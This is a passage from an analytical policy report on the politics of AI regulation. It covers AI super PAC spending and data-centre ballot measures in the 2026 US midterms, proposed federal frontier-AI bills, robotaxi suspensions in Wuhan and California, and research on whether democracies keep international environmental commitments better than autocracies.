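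Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of it go to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Five days before the election, Sledge calculated that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their candidates did much better in safe seats than in competitive ones:

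| Contest | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores came second |
| General election, South Carolina Senate seat | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Closest general-election races | Both networks backed Republicans | Most of these Republicans lost |
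| Safe seats | Leading the Future put most of its general-election effort here | The favourites won |

The primary was a poor test of whether supporting AI regulation loses a candidate votes. Bores had co-authored New York's RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat also shows that the side with more money could lose.

Wins in safe seats are weak evidence of influence over voters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, says that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI networks modelled themselves, spent money on many candidates who were going to win anyway. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on favourites may still earn goodwill from future members of Congress. White thinks these groups' power depends largely on lawmakers' fear of them,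 and that Fairshake's losses have weakened that power.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Yet most Republicans backed by Public First's side in the closest races also lost, which suggests voters were punishing a party more than a position on AI. Many voters may not have known the candidates' positions on AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject.

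### Local votes on data centres

Voters' views were clearer when the question was on the ballot. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) tracked 47 local measures in ten states. The side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them and took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. Ballotpedia, an elections website, used a narrower count and found that the same side won 40 of 41 measures.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction (%) |
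|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on allowing data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74 |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51 |
| Financial condition on tax breaks | 1 | 87 |

In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on the city council's rezoning of about 546 acres for data centres. About 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

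These places were not typical of the country, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But exit polls found similar opposition nationally. In the CBS News poll, 76 percent of voters, including 62 percent of Republicans, opposed a data centre in their own community. Opposition had also grown quickly, from 49 percent early in the year to 61 percent by the summer in Annenberg polling, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

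Some of this opposition is about location. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 percent to 40 on data centres nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town. People who object only to a nearby site might be satisfied if the company built elsewhere, which would not slow AI. Other voters object to the whole build-out. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) surveyed 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October and found that 52 percent thought new data centres were bad for the country, while 26 percent thought they were good.

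### How much AI affected the vote for Congress

Pollsters got very different answers when they asked whether data centres had influenced people's votes:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | Were AI data centres a crucial factor? | About 25% |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | Were data centres the most important issue? | 3% |
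| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove your vote? | 1% for AI |

The wording explains much of the difference. TrueDot split its sample of 1,952 registered voters at random and asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. Of these, 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". The other half first had the chance to say that the positions had not influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said the positions had influenced them. People are apparently more likely to say an issue influenced them when the question assumes that it did. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but random assignment makes the comparison between the two halves fairly trustworthy.

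Even the 33 percent includes people who would have voted the same way without the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but Republicans who opposed them still voted mostly for Republicans. Other issues ranked higher, including the cost of living. In the NBC exit poll, nine in ten voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor. In the AP Voter Poll, according to PBS News, about four in ten wanted to express opposition to Trump with their vote for Congress.

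The results of individual races can support either view. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio".

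Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. Showing that this position hurt them would require comparing that figure with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres, so heavy losses for the party would remove many boosters even if no voter cared about AI.

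There is also evidence against a large effect. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns may also have used the message mainly in difficult races, where Democrats would have done worse whatever they advertised.

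Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, claims a much larger effect. Its memo, reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), cites a Hart Research survey in which battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points. Neither party had led in August. A party can lead on an issue without gaining many votes from it, especially if it also leads on others. Lundry's view, that data centres were a real issue but not the main one, fits the polls best.

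Politicians responded to concerns about AI before they knew how many votes were at stake. Campaigns and their allies spent $311 million on advertisements mentioning AI data centres, about four times what the AI super PACs spent on all their federal races. Democrats accounted for $234 million of it. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, who noticed that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Such shifts can affect policy even if few people voted on the issue.

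### Electricity bills, jobs and severe risks

In TrueDot's survey, voters most often chose higher electricity bills as their biggest concern about data centres (23 percent), compared with 15 percent for harms from AI, 15 percent for strain on the grid and 13 percent for water use. Lundry argues that data centres were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against.

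People also wanted more say in the decisions. In the same survey, 28 percent said the feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent said the data centres themselves had. A local vote or a better offer to residents might calm this anger without any rule on what AI developers do.

There is less evidence on jobs, and it comes mostly from conversations. Mamo heard young union members in Michigan worry that they would take on debt and spend years learning a trade, only for AI to eliminate the work. Mamo admitted that policymakers had no robust answer yet, and that rules on AI-related layoffs would be hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell when automation caused a job loss. This may be one reason so much anger about AI was directed at data centres, which a town can refuse to approve.

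There is little sign that severe risks moved many votes. Some candidates did raise them, including Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But when El-Sayed called AI the most important issue before the election, he was talking about jobs and affordability. TrueDot's category of "AI harms" could include anything from a chatbot's bad advice to a catastrophe, so even its 15 percent overstates how many people were mainly thinking of severe risks.

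Voters may support frontier safety rules without demanding them. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that the share of Americans naming AI as a policy priority more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026, but only to 16 percent. Many Americans trusted neither party to handle the issue. A politician who proposed strict rules for AI laboratories would therefore risk little public backlash but could expect only a modest reward.

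### Trump's change of tone

In August 2026 Trump warned that communities which refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor". On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). But by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

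The election could explain this change, since a president who cannot run again still needs allies in Congress. But some of the change came before the election. On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence official suggests that national security was at least part of the motive, as it was when the White House restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. Polls had also pointed to Republican losses well before November, so both the election and national security could explain the change.

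Trump's next major statement was less conciliatory. On November 19, more than two weeks after the defeat, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The audience may have mattered, because American presidents often resist foreign rules that could bind American companies. Still, Trump probably would not have said this if losing the election had persuaded him to accept strict limits. He seems to have become more willing to talk about AI's dangers while making few new concessions on policy.

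### Three proposals for federal rules

Members of Congress have proposed much stricter constraints than the president has endorsed. By December 4, 2026, there were three major proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force. They differ in how closely the government would supervise developers:

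| Proposal | Sponsor or supporters | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat in the Senate | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Includes one Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for unintended actions by models against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

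Even the FRONTIER Act would go further than California's law, which does not let any official stop a release. Like China's filing system, the MONITOR Act would require a check before launch, but it would cover advanced models rather than services that can sway public opinion.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that could directly slow the development of more capable systems. It would also cover what companies do internally before they release a model. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, just before a new president took office.

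Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by the end of its two-year term, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals after the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic control should help the proposals get hearings and votes, but it will not be enough to make them law, because most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Trump could veto anything that passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

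Those votes are possible. On Newsweek's scorecard, the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress held similar views on AI safety and regulation, and differed clearly only on data centres. Members may find it easier to cooperate on frontier models because neither party has made them a campaign issue. But similar averages can hide large disagreements about particular rules, and so far only one Republican has supported the most ambitious proposal.

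A deal would probably have to include something for opponents of state regulation. Leading the Future and the White House want federal law to pre-empt state AI laws, which none of the three proposals would do. A deal could exchange some pre-emption for binding federal rules, although both parties attacked a similar House draft in June. Democrats also have less reason to make that trade now that they control which bills reach a vote.

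Limits on what households pay for data centres look more likely to pass than any of the three, since voters in both parties are angry about their bills, but they could still fail. Before the election, Republicans tried to pass a Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped companies from charging consumers and small businesses for grid upgrades for data centres. The bill failed, and its sponsor, Jon Husted, then lost to Brown.

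## How China and the United States halted robotaxis

China's chatbot rules and the bills in Congress are hard to compare directly because they deal with different products and different fears. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, are easier to compare. *A slow but steady acceleration*, The Wire China's report on the industry, cites a German consultancy that rates two Chinese operators, Pony.ai and WeRide, as nearly equal in most respects to Waymo, the American leader. In both countries the cars threaten the same group of workers and fail in similar ways. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars blocking roads, and about three months later more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan.

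The two countries' labour markets are less alike. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in 2024, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to Inquirer's *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace*. Many people there turn to driving when they lose other work, so robotaxis threaten the unemployed as well as current drivers.

### Wuhan in 2024

By summer 2024, Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in Wuhan and planned to add 1,000 by the end of the year. The fleet was still small compared with the city's estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, but its fares were very low. Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) describes a ride of almost ten kilometres that cost 14 yuan (about $2) after a discount, roughly a third of the price of a comparable premium ride with a human driver.

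In late June a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe Automotive Passenger Transportation, complained in a public letter that technology was leaving poor people hungry, and asked for more limits on where robotaxis could drive. Sheehan notes that more of the letter was about ride-hailing apps than robotaxis, but the part about robotaxis caused the argument online. A couple of weeks later a Baidu car hit a jaywalker, who was not seriously hurt, and the threat to drivers' livelihoods became a top topic on Chinese social media.

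The letter and the online outcry are well documented, but a drivers' strike is only a rumour. Someone told Sheehan that taxi drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. He could find no record of this online. Censors may have removed any posts about it, although he thinks such thorough removal would be unusual. He finds the story somewhat credible because policymakers reacted so strongly to what was otherwise a short online row. That is weak evidence, since the poor job market could also explain their reaction.

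It is less clear what the government did next. The Wire China reports that the city reduced its support for robotaxis, which slowed Baidu's expansion. According to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), regulators went further and froze approvals for several months in late 2024 to calm the public. Zhai (2025), in *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?*, describes a "policy cooling-off period" of nearly six months that was ending in December 2024, so it would have begun around July. Bloomberg gives no source for the freeze, Zhai quotes an industry insider, and neither mentions a published order.

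Any freeze that began in July was incomplete, because around the end of that month Hengqin, an island in southern China, opened all its public roads to driverless tests.

There is better evidence for when the caution ended. Wuhan announced on December 30 that the province had approved its new regulation to promote driverless vehicles, and Beijing's legislature passed a similar one the next day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025) records that the city issued its first eight demonstration permits in July 2025. Officials may therefore have delayed approvals partly to wait for these local laws, not only because of the outcry.

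The delay had little lasting effect on the industry. Pony.ai had about 300 robotaxis in the summer of 2024 and about 1,160 at the end of 2025. This weakens Scanlon's use of the Wuhan episode as a sign that fear of unrest will slow China's adoption of AI.

### Wuhan in 2026

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's streets, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. Some passengers could not get out for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. Local police said the likely cause was a systems fault. Nearly four months later, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed any details.

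On April 14 three ministries called for nationwide self-inspections and closer supervision of emergency responses, according to Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies. The evidence for a freeze on permits is weaker. Unnamed people told Bloomberg in late April that regulators had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, which kept companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*, and the ministries did not respond to questions.

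Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) supports the claim that regulators imposed a pause, but also reports that Pony.ai and WeRide had added hundreds of cars that year. The companies may have added the cars before April or under permits they already held; if not, the freeze was incomplete.

Most existing services kept running. Authorities suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan, but Pony.ai said its cars were operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Shenzhen even loosened its rules during the reported freeze. It revised its law on driverless vehicles on May 25, effective July 1, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

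Regulators finished their review in late June and gradually began issuing permits again in some cities. This account also comes from unnamed people, whom Bloomberg quotes in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). But at least one company, Momenta, announced in July that it had a new permit to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, as Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026) reports. From early July, Wuhan residents also posted videos of Baidu's cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside.

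### Waymo on California's freeways

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars and approval from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

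In June Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It updated its software and returned to the freeways around the end of July.

State regulators were still letting Waymo expand. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area, including San Diego and Sacramento (CPUC, 2026).

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On November 11 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones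 where people were working (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

The ban applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo has to prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before freeway rides can resume. The DMV gave no timeline, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

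### Opposition in New York and Boston

In some American states and cities, opponents stopped robotaxis before a paid service began. Governor Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in New York State outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on February 19, 2026, after legislators and labour groups opposed it, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). Semafor's *NY Gov. Hochul nixes plans for Waymo expansion* (2026) lists transit workers and ride-hailing drivers among the opponents.

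Hochul's spokesperson said she withdrew the proposal because "the support was not there", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026). The spokesperson did not mention jobs or safety. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, praised the decision, according to The Star's *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026).

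New York City let its Waymo trial expire on March 31, coincidentally the same day as the Wuhan breakdown. The trial had only eight cars, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not appear eager to revive it, according to *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (Zipper, 2026).

A proposed Boston ordinance would ban driverless cars until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs and set permit rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025). Even then, each car would need a human operator. An advisory committee with seats for four labour organisations would recommend whether to allow the cars at all (Reason, 2025). The Teamsters (2025), a union that represents many drivers, argued that the cars threatened public safety and workers' livelihoods. In late October 2025, the city councillor in charge of the review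 said the proposal needed more work before a vote (Claims Journal, 2025).

Portland, Oregon, was also undecided in July 2026, when a council committee was debating limits on fleet size and whether the city wanted driverless cars at all (Pickar, 2026, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*).

### Comparing the decisions

| | Wuhan, 2024 | Wuhan, 2026 | California, 2026 | New York State, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
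| Trigger | Taxi company's letter and online outcry | More than 100 cars stopped in traffic | Cars entered a construction zone and one tried to pass police | Opposition from legislators and labour |
| Deciding body | Unnamed regulators | National regulators, probably the three ministries behind the review | State DMV | Governor |
| Speed | Weeks or months, depending on the account | Within a month | Six days after the first November incident | Before any paid service began |
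| Geographic reach | Unclear | New permits nationwide, plus Baidu's service in Wuhan | California's freeways, though Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere | The state outside New York City |
| Stated reason | None published | None published for the freeze, though the inspections concerned safety | Imminent hazard to the public | Too little support |
| Time to reversal | Several months | About three months | Apparently still in force in early December | No reversal by late April |

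### Whether jobs or safety drove each halt

Concern about jobs best explains what happened in Wuhan in 2024. The only accident was minor and came after the letter, and Bloomberg linked the freeze to drivers' fears for their jobs. Officials did not confirm this at the time, and Wuhan's government did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the risk to jobs.

Safety concerns are a more likely explanation for the 2026 pause in permits than a wish to protect drivers' jobs. If regulators had used the breakdown as an excuse to protect drivers, they would probably have limited fleet sizes or set conditions about jobs when they resumed issuing permits. Instead, one of the first known permits was in Shenzhen, which had just made it easier for companies to enter the market. But anxiety about jobs could still have made officials act faster, because another Baidu failure in the same city might have revived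 the anger of 2024.

Regulators reacted more strongly to the Wuhan breakdown than the number of people hurt would explain. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by the company Hello hit two pedestrians in the city of Zhuzhou, putting both in intensive care, and authorities suspended Hello's service in that city. The Wuhan breakdown led to a national freeze, although the reports describe stranded passengers and blocked traffic, not injuries. Bamboo Works suggests that when a hundred cars stop at once, the failure begins to look like a problem with infrastructure rather than with a product. On this view, regulators worried that a single fault could disable a whole fleet.

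Publicity may matter too. Chinese censors suppressed news of earlier accidents involving assisted driving, according to Oman Observer's *China delays production of self-driving cars*. But when a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025 and killed three university students, the news spread quickly and regulators became more cautious. By that December they had approved only two of nine carmakers' plans to sell self-driving cars, according to The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025). The deaths alone might have caused this caution, so the case does not separate the effect of publicity from that of the danger.

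California's freeway ban was almost certainly about safety. The DMV objected to a specific fault that had recurred after a recall, and it let Waymo keep operating on city streets. The agency had also shown little interest in protecting drivers' jobs. In April 2026 it adopted rules that allowed driverless trucks in the state (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), although labour groups had repeatedly supported bills to restrict or ban them. Governor Newsom had vetoed at least one of those bills (FreightWaves, *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*). The viral video may have hastened the ban, but electoral pressure is an unlikely cause because the order came eight days after the midterms.

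In New York and Boston, by contrast, organised workers were central to the opposition. They could pressure elected politicians, whereas the DMV acts on permits and safety records. American drivers therefore had the most influence where robotaxis still needed a politician's approval to start. In Wuhan, drivers seem to have slowed a service that was already running, even though they could not vote anyone out.

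### Stopping and restarting

Chinese regulators can restrict a technology nationwide without a new law or even a published order. The United States has no federal safety law for driverless cars, and Gioino reports that bills to create one failed in 2017 and 2021. A new version was still a draft in May 2026. California could not stop Waymo's freeway rides in Phoenix or Miami, so the halt reached those cities only because the company chose to extend it.

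California's order was stricter in one respect, however, because it took a working service off the freeways, while the Chinese freeze mainly prevented growth and left companies other than Baidu on the road. California's restrictions can also last. The California Assembly Transportation Committee records that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits to deploy cars and to test them without a human operator. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in a 2023 accident, and General Motors eventually closed the project.

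American authorities do not always suspend robotaxis after a large failure. The San Francisco power cut affected a fleet of 800 to 1,000 Waymo cars, some of which blocked emergency vehicles. City officials complained at a hearing that police and rescue workers had to move the cars themselves, and Waymo updated its software. Gioino calls the incident probably the closest parallel to Wuhan, but reports no suspension. The San Francisco cars failed when traffic signals lost power, whereas police in Wuhan suspected a fault in the system itself.

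One safety disadvantage of China's quick restart is that outsiders cannot judge whether the breakdown could happen again, because regulators published neither its cause nor what companies had to fix. The DMV published its objection and the condition for lifting the ban, which makes it harder for the agency to let Waymo return merely because the company or its passengers are impatient.

The Chinese and American governments each restrained a leading domestic robotaxi company, even though the two countries' firms are competing for markets abroad. Rivalry therefore does not rule out at least a limited halt after a visible failure. It may shorten the halt, since Bloomberg interpreted China's decision to resume issuing permits as a sign that competing with the United States was a priority again.

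It would be harder to halt a dangerous AI model in the same way. Robotaxis need permits to operate and break down in public view, whereas a model used only inside a company needs no such permit and can fail unseen. Regulators also acted on robotaxis only after something had gone wrong, which may be too late for a model that could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails.

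## Regime type and constraints across many countries

Comparing China and the United States can't isolate the effect of elections because the two countries differ in too many other ways. Researchers have compared far more countries on other subjects, above all the environment, where treaties require governments to make sacrifices now to prevent harm later. An AI agreement would require something similar, although few environmental treaties restrict a technology that governments also want for their militaries.

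### Environmental promises and emissions

Democracies sign more environmental treaties than autocracies. Neumayer (2002), in *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?*, compared up to 175 countries on four agreements covering climate change, the ozone layer, hazardous chemicals and genetically modified organisms. He left out treaties that nearly every state had joined, because joining those often places no burden on a state. He measured democracy mainly with ratings of political rights and civil liberties from Freedom House, an American organisation.

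Neumayer estimated that, at the same income per person and population, countries rated "not free" were 42 percentage points less likely than free ones to have signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change by November 2000, and 31 points less likely to have signed the agreement on genetically modified organisms. He found no reliable difference for the agreement on hazardous chemicals. Rich democracies do not explain the pattern, since the Kyoto gap was still 37 points when he excluded them.

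A signature can mean very little, however. The United States had signed the Kyoto Protocol by then but never ratified it. China had also signed, but the protocol set no limit on China's emissions. Neumayer came closer to measuring what governments do by checking what share of the required reports they had filed under a convention on trade in endangered species, although filing a report is much easier than closing a power station. The share was 23 percentage points lower in countries that were not free than in free ones.

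Research on climate policy shows the difference between promises and results more clearly. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, Bättig and Bernauer (2009) examined 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They scored each country's commitment from 0 to 1, based on whether and how quickly it had ratified the two main climate treaties, and whether it submitted its reports and paid its contributions on time. They compared this score with emissions, holding income, trade and several other factors constant.

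Moving from China's level of democracy, the lowest on the scale, to Canada's, the highest, raised the commitment score by about 0.19. It improved the score for carbon dioxide emissions per person by only 0.06 and had no significant effect on how fast those emissions grew. Democracies did worse on a third measure, emissions relative to national income. Rich democracies had especially large gaps between their commitments and their results.

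The scores for individual countries show how little the average reveals about China and the United States:

| Country | Commitment score | Average yearly change in greenhouse gas emissions per person, 1990–2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.95 | −0.6 |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3 |
| Norway | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| China | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Japan | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| India | 0.60 | 2.9 |

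China scored slightly higher than the United States on commitment, while its emissions grew much faster from a lower starting point. Predictions of the two countries' promises based on their political systems would have been wrong in both cases.

Neumayer had expected a weaker link between democracy and results. Voters can easily see whether their government has signed a treaty, but results depend on many things the government doesn't control, take years to appear and are often hard to monitor. Safety testing inside AI companies is at least as hard for voters to monitor. An elected government could therefore win credit for a frontier safety rule and then enforce it badly.

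Bättig and Bernauer found that democracies did worse than non-democracies at slowing emissions from transport, though the evidence was fairly weak, and no worse on electricity and heating. They suggest that elected governments hesitate to restrict how people travel, and that a few large power plants are easier to supervise than millions of vehicles. Training frontier models resembles electricity generation in this respect, because only a few companies do it. Limits on the chatbots that people use every day might meet more resistance.

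Less encouragingly, countries facing more severe climate change made no stronger commitments. Bättig and Bernauer think the public may not yet have understood the science, or each country may have hoped others would bear the cost of cutting emissions. Either could happen with AI, even if the risk of a catastrophe grew.

The advantage of democracies may also be limited to a particular period. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025) counted the formal international organisations that each state belonged to from 1816 to 2023. Over the whole period, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 democracy scale was associated with about one extra membership, which is small compared with the average state's 68 memberships in 2023.

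When they repeated the analysis for every 11-year window, the link appeared mainly just after the Second World War and from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s, when many countries were becoming democratic. Since 2000 it has generally been absent. Fairley and colleagues point out that populist parties have turned some democracies against international organisations, while autocracies have founded their own. The environmental studies use data from 2004 or earlier, so they may overstate how much more willing democracies now are than autocracies to accept an international commitment.

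### Which governments cooperate with each other

A US-China agreement would pair a democracy with an autocracy, and several studies find that such pairs have the most trouble cooperating. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used game theory to model how institutions affect a leader's ability to make believable promises, survive a failed policy and adapt when circumstances change. Her model predicts that two democracies or two autocracies will cooperate more readily than a mixed pair, and records of how states had behaved towards one another supported this.

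Other research partly agrees. Leeds and Davis (1999), in *Beneath the Surface*, found that between 1953 and 1978 democracies behaved more cooperatively than other states, especially towards each other, while non-democracies were less cooperative towards democracies. Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2000), in *Free to Trade*, found that pairs of democracies traded more openly than mixed pairs from 1960 to 1990. Much of this evidence comes from the Cold War, when the largest autocracies and democracies belonged to hostile alliances, so the effects of political systems and alliances are hard to separate.

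Trade may also affect whether regime type matters. *What Drives International Cooperation?*, a study of World Trade Organization negotiations, found that democracies were more cooperative, including with various autocracies, but only where the two sides traded heavily. China and the United States trade heavily, which would favor cooperation if the finding extended to AI. But export controls on chips, one of their main disputes, are meant to reduce trade in the technology at issue.

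Autocracies also differ in how much they cooperate with other states. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Mattes and Rodríguez argue that accountable leaders, limits on sudden policy changes, and openness about decisions help a state cooperate. Single-party regimes tend to have more of these features than military regimes or those dominated by one leader. Using records of interactions between states from 1990 to 2004, they found that single-party regimes were more cooperative than other autocracies.

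This matches what Weeks found about the credibility of threats, and it raises the same doubt about whether China still counts as a single-party regime. Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, add that leaders can partly choose how constrained they are. Democracies usually constrain their leaders more, but an elected leader can sometimes escape those constraints and an autocrat can sometimes accept more. They still think regime type matters, because escaping constraints is harder and riskier for elected leaders than for autocrats, while accepting them is harder and riskier for autocrats.

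### Treaties that change nothing

A good record of keeping treaties may show only that the treaties required little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their agreements, but argue that this is often because states write agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway.

Suppose 100 states consider a treaty limiting some activity, and 70 of them are already below the limit. All 70 sign. Five of the other 30 also sign, perhaps to please an ally, and then ignore the limit. The treaty has a compliance rate of 93 percent (70 of 75) but has not changed any state's behaviour.

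This selection problem also affects comparisons of democracies and autocracies. The free countries in Neumayer's study might have signed more treaties because they cared more about the environment, or because they expected to have to change less to comply. He controlled for income and population, but not for how much each country would have had to change.

Democracies might also choose their promises more carefully. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking their word and therefore design agreements they expect to keep. This may lead them to prefer limited or flexible alliances. If so, a democracy could have an excellent compliance record because it had promised less.

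The climate results can be consistent with this, even though democracies there promised more than they delivered. Bättig and Bernauer compared countries' support for the climate negotiations with their actual emissions, and did not measure whether each country met its legal targets. A government could carefully negotiate a weak treaty and meet every formal duty in it while its emissions kept rising, leaving a large gap between its words and its results.

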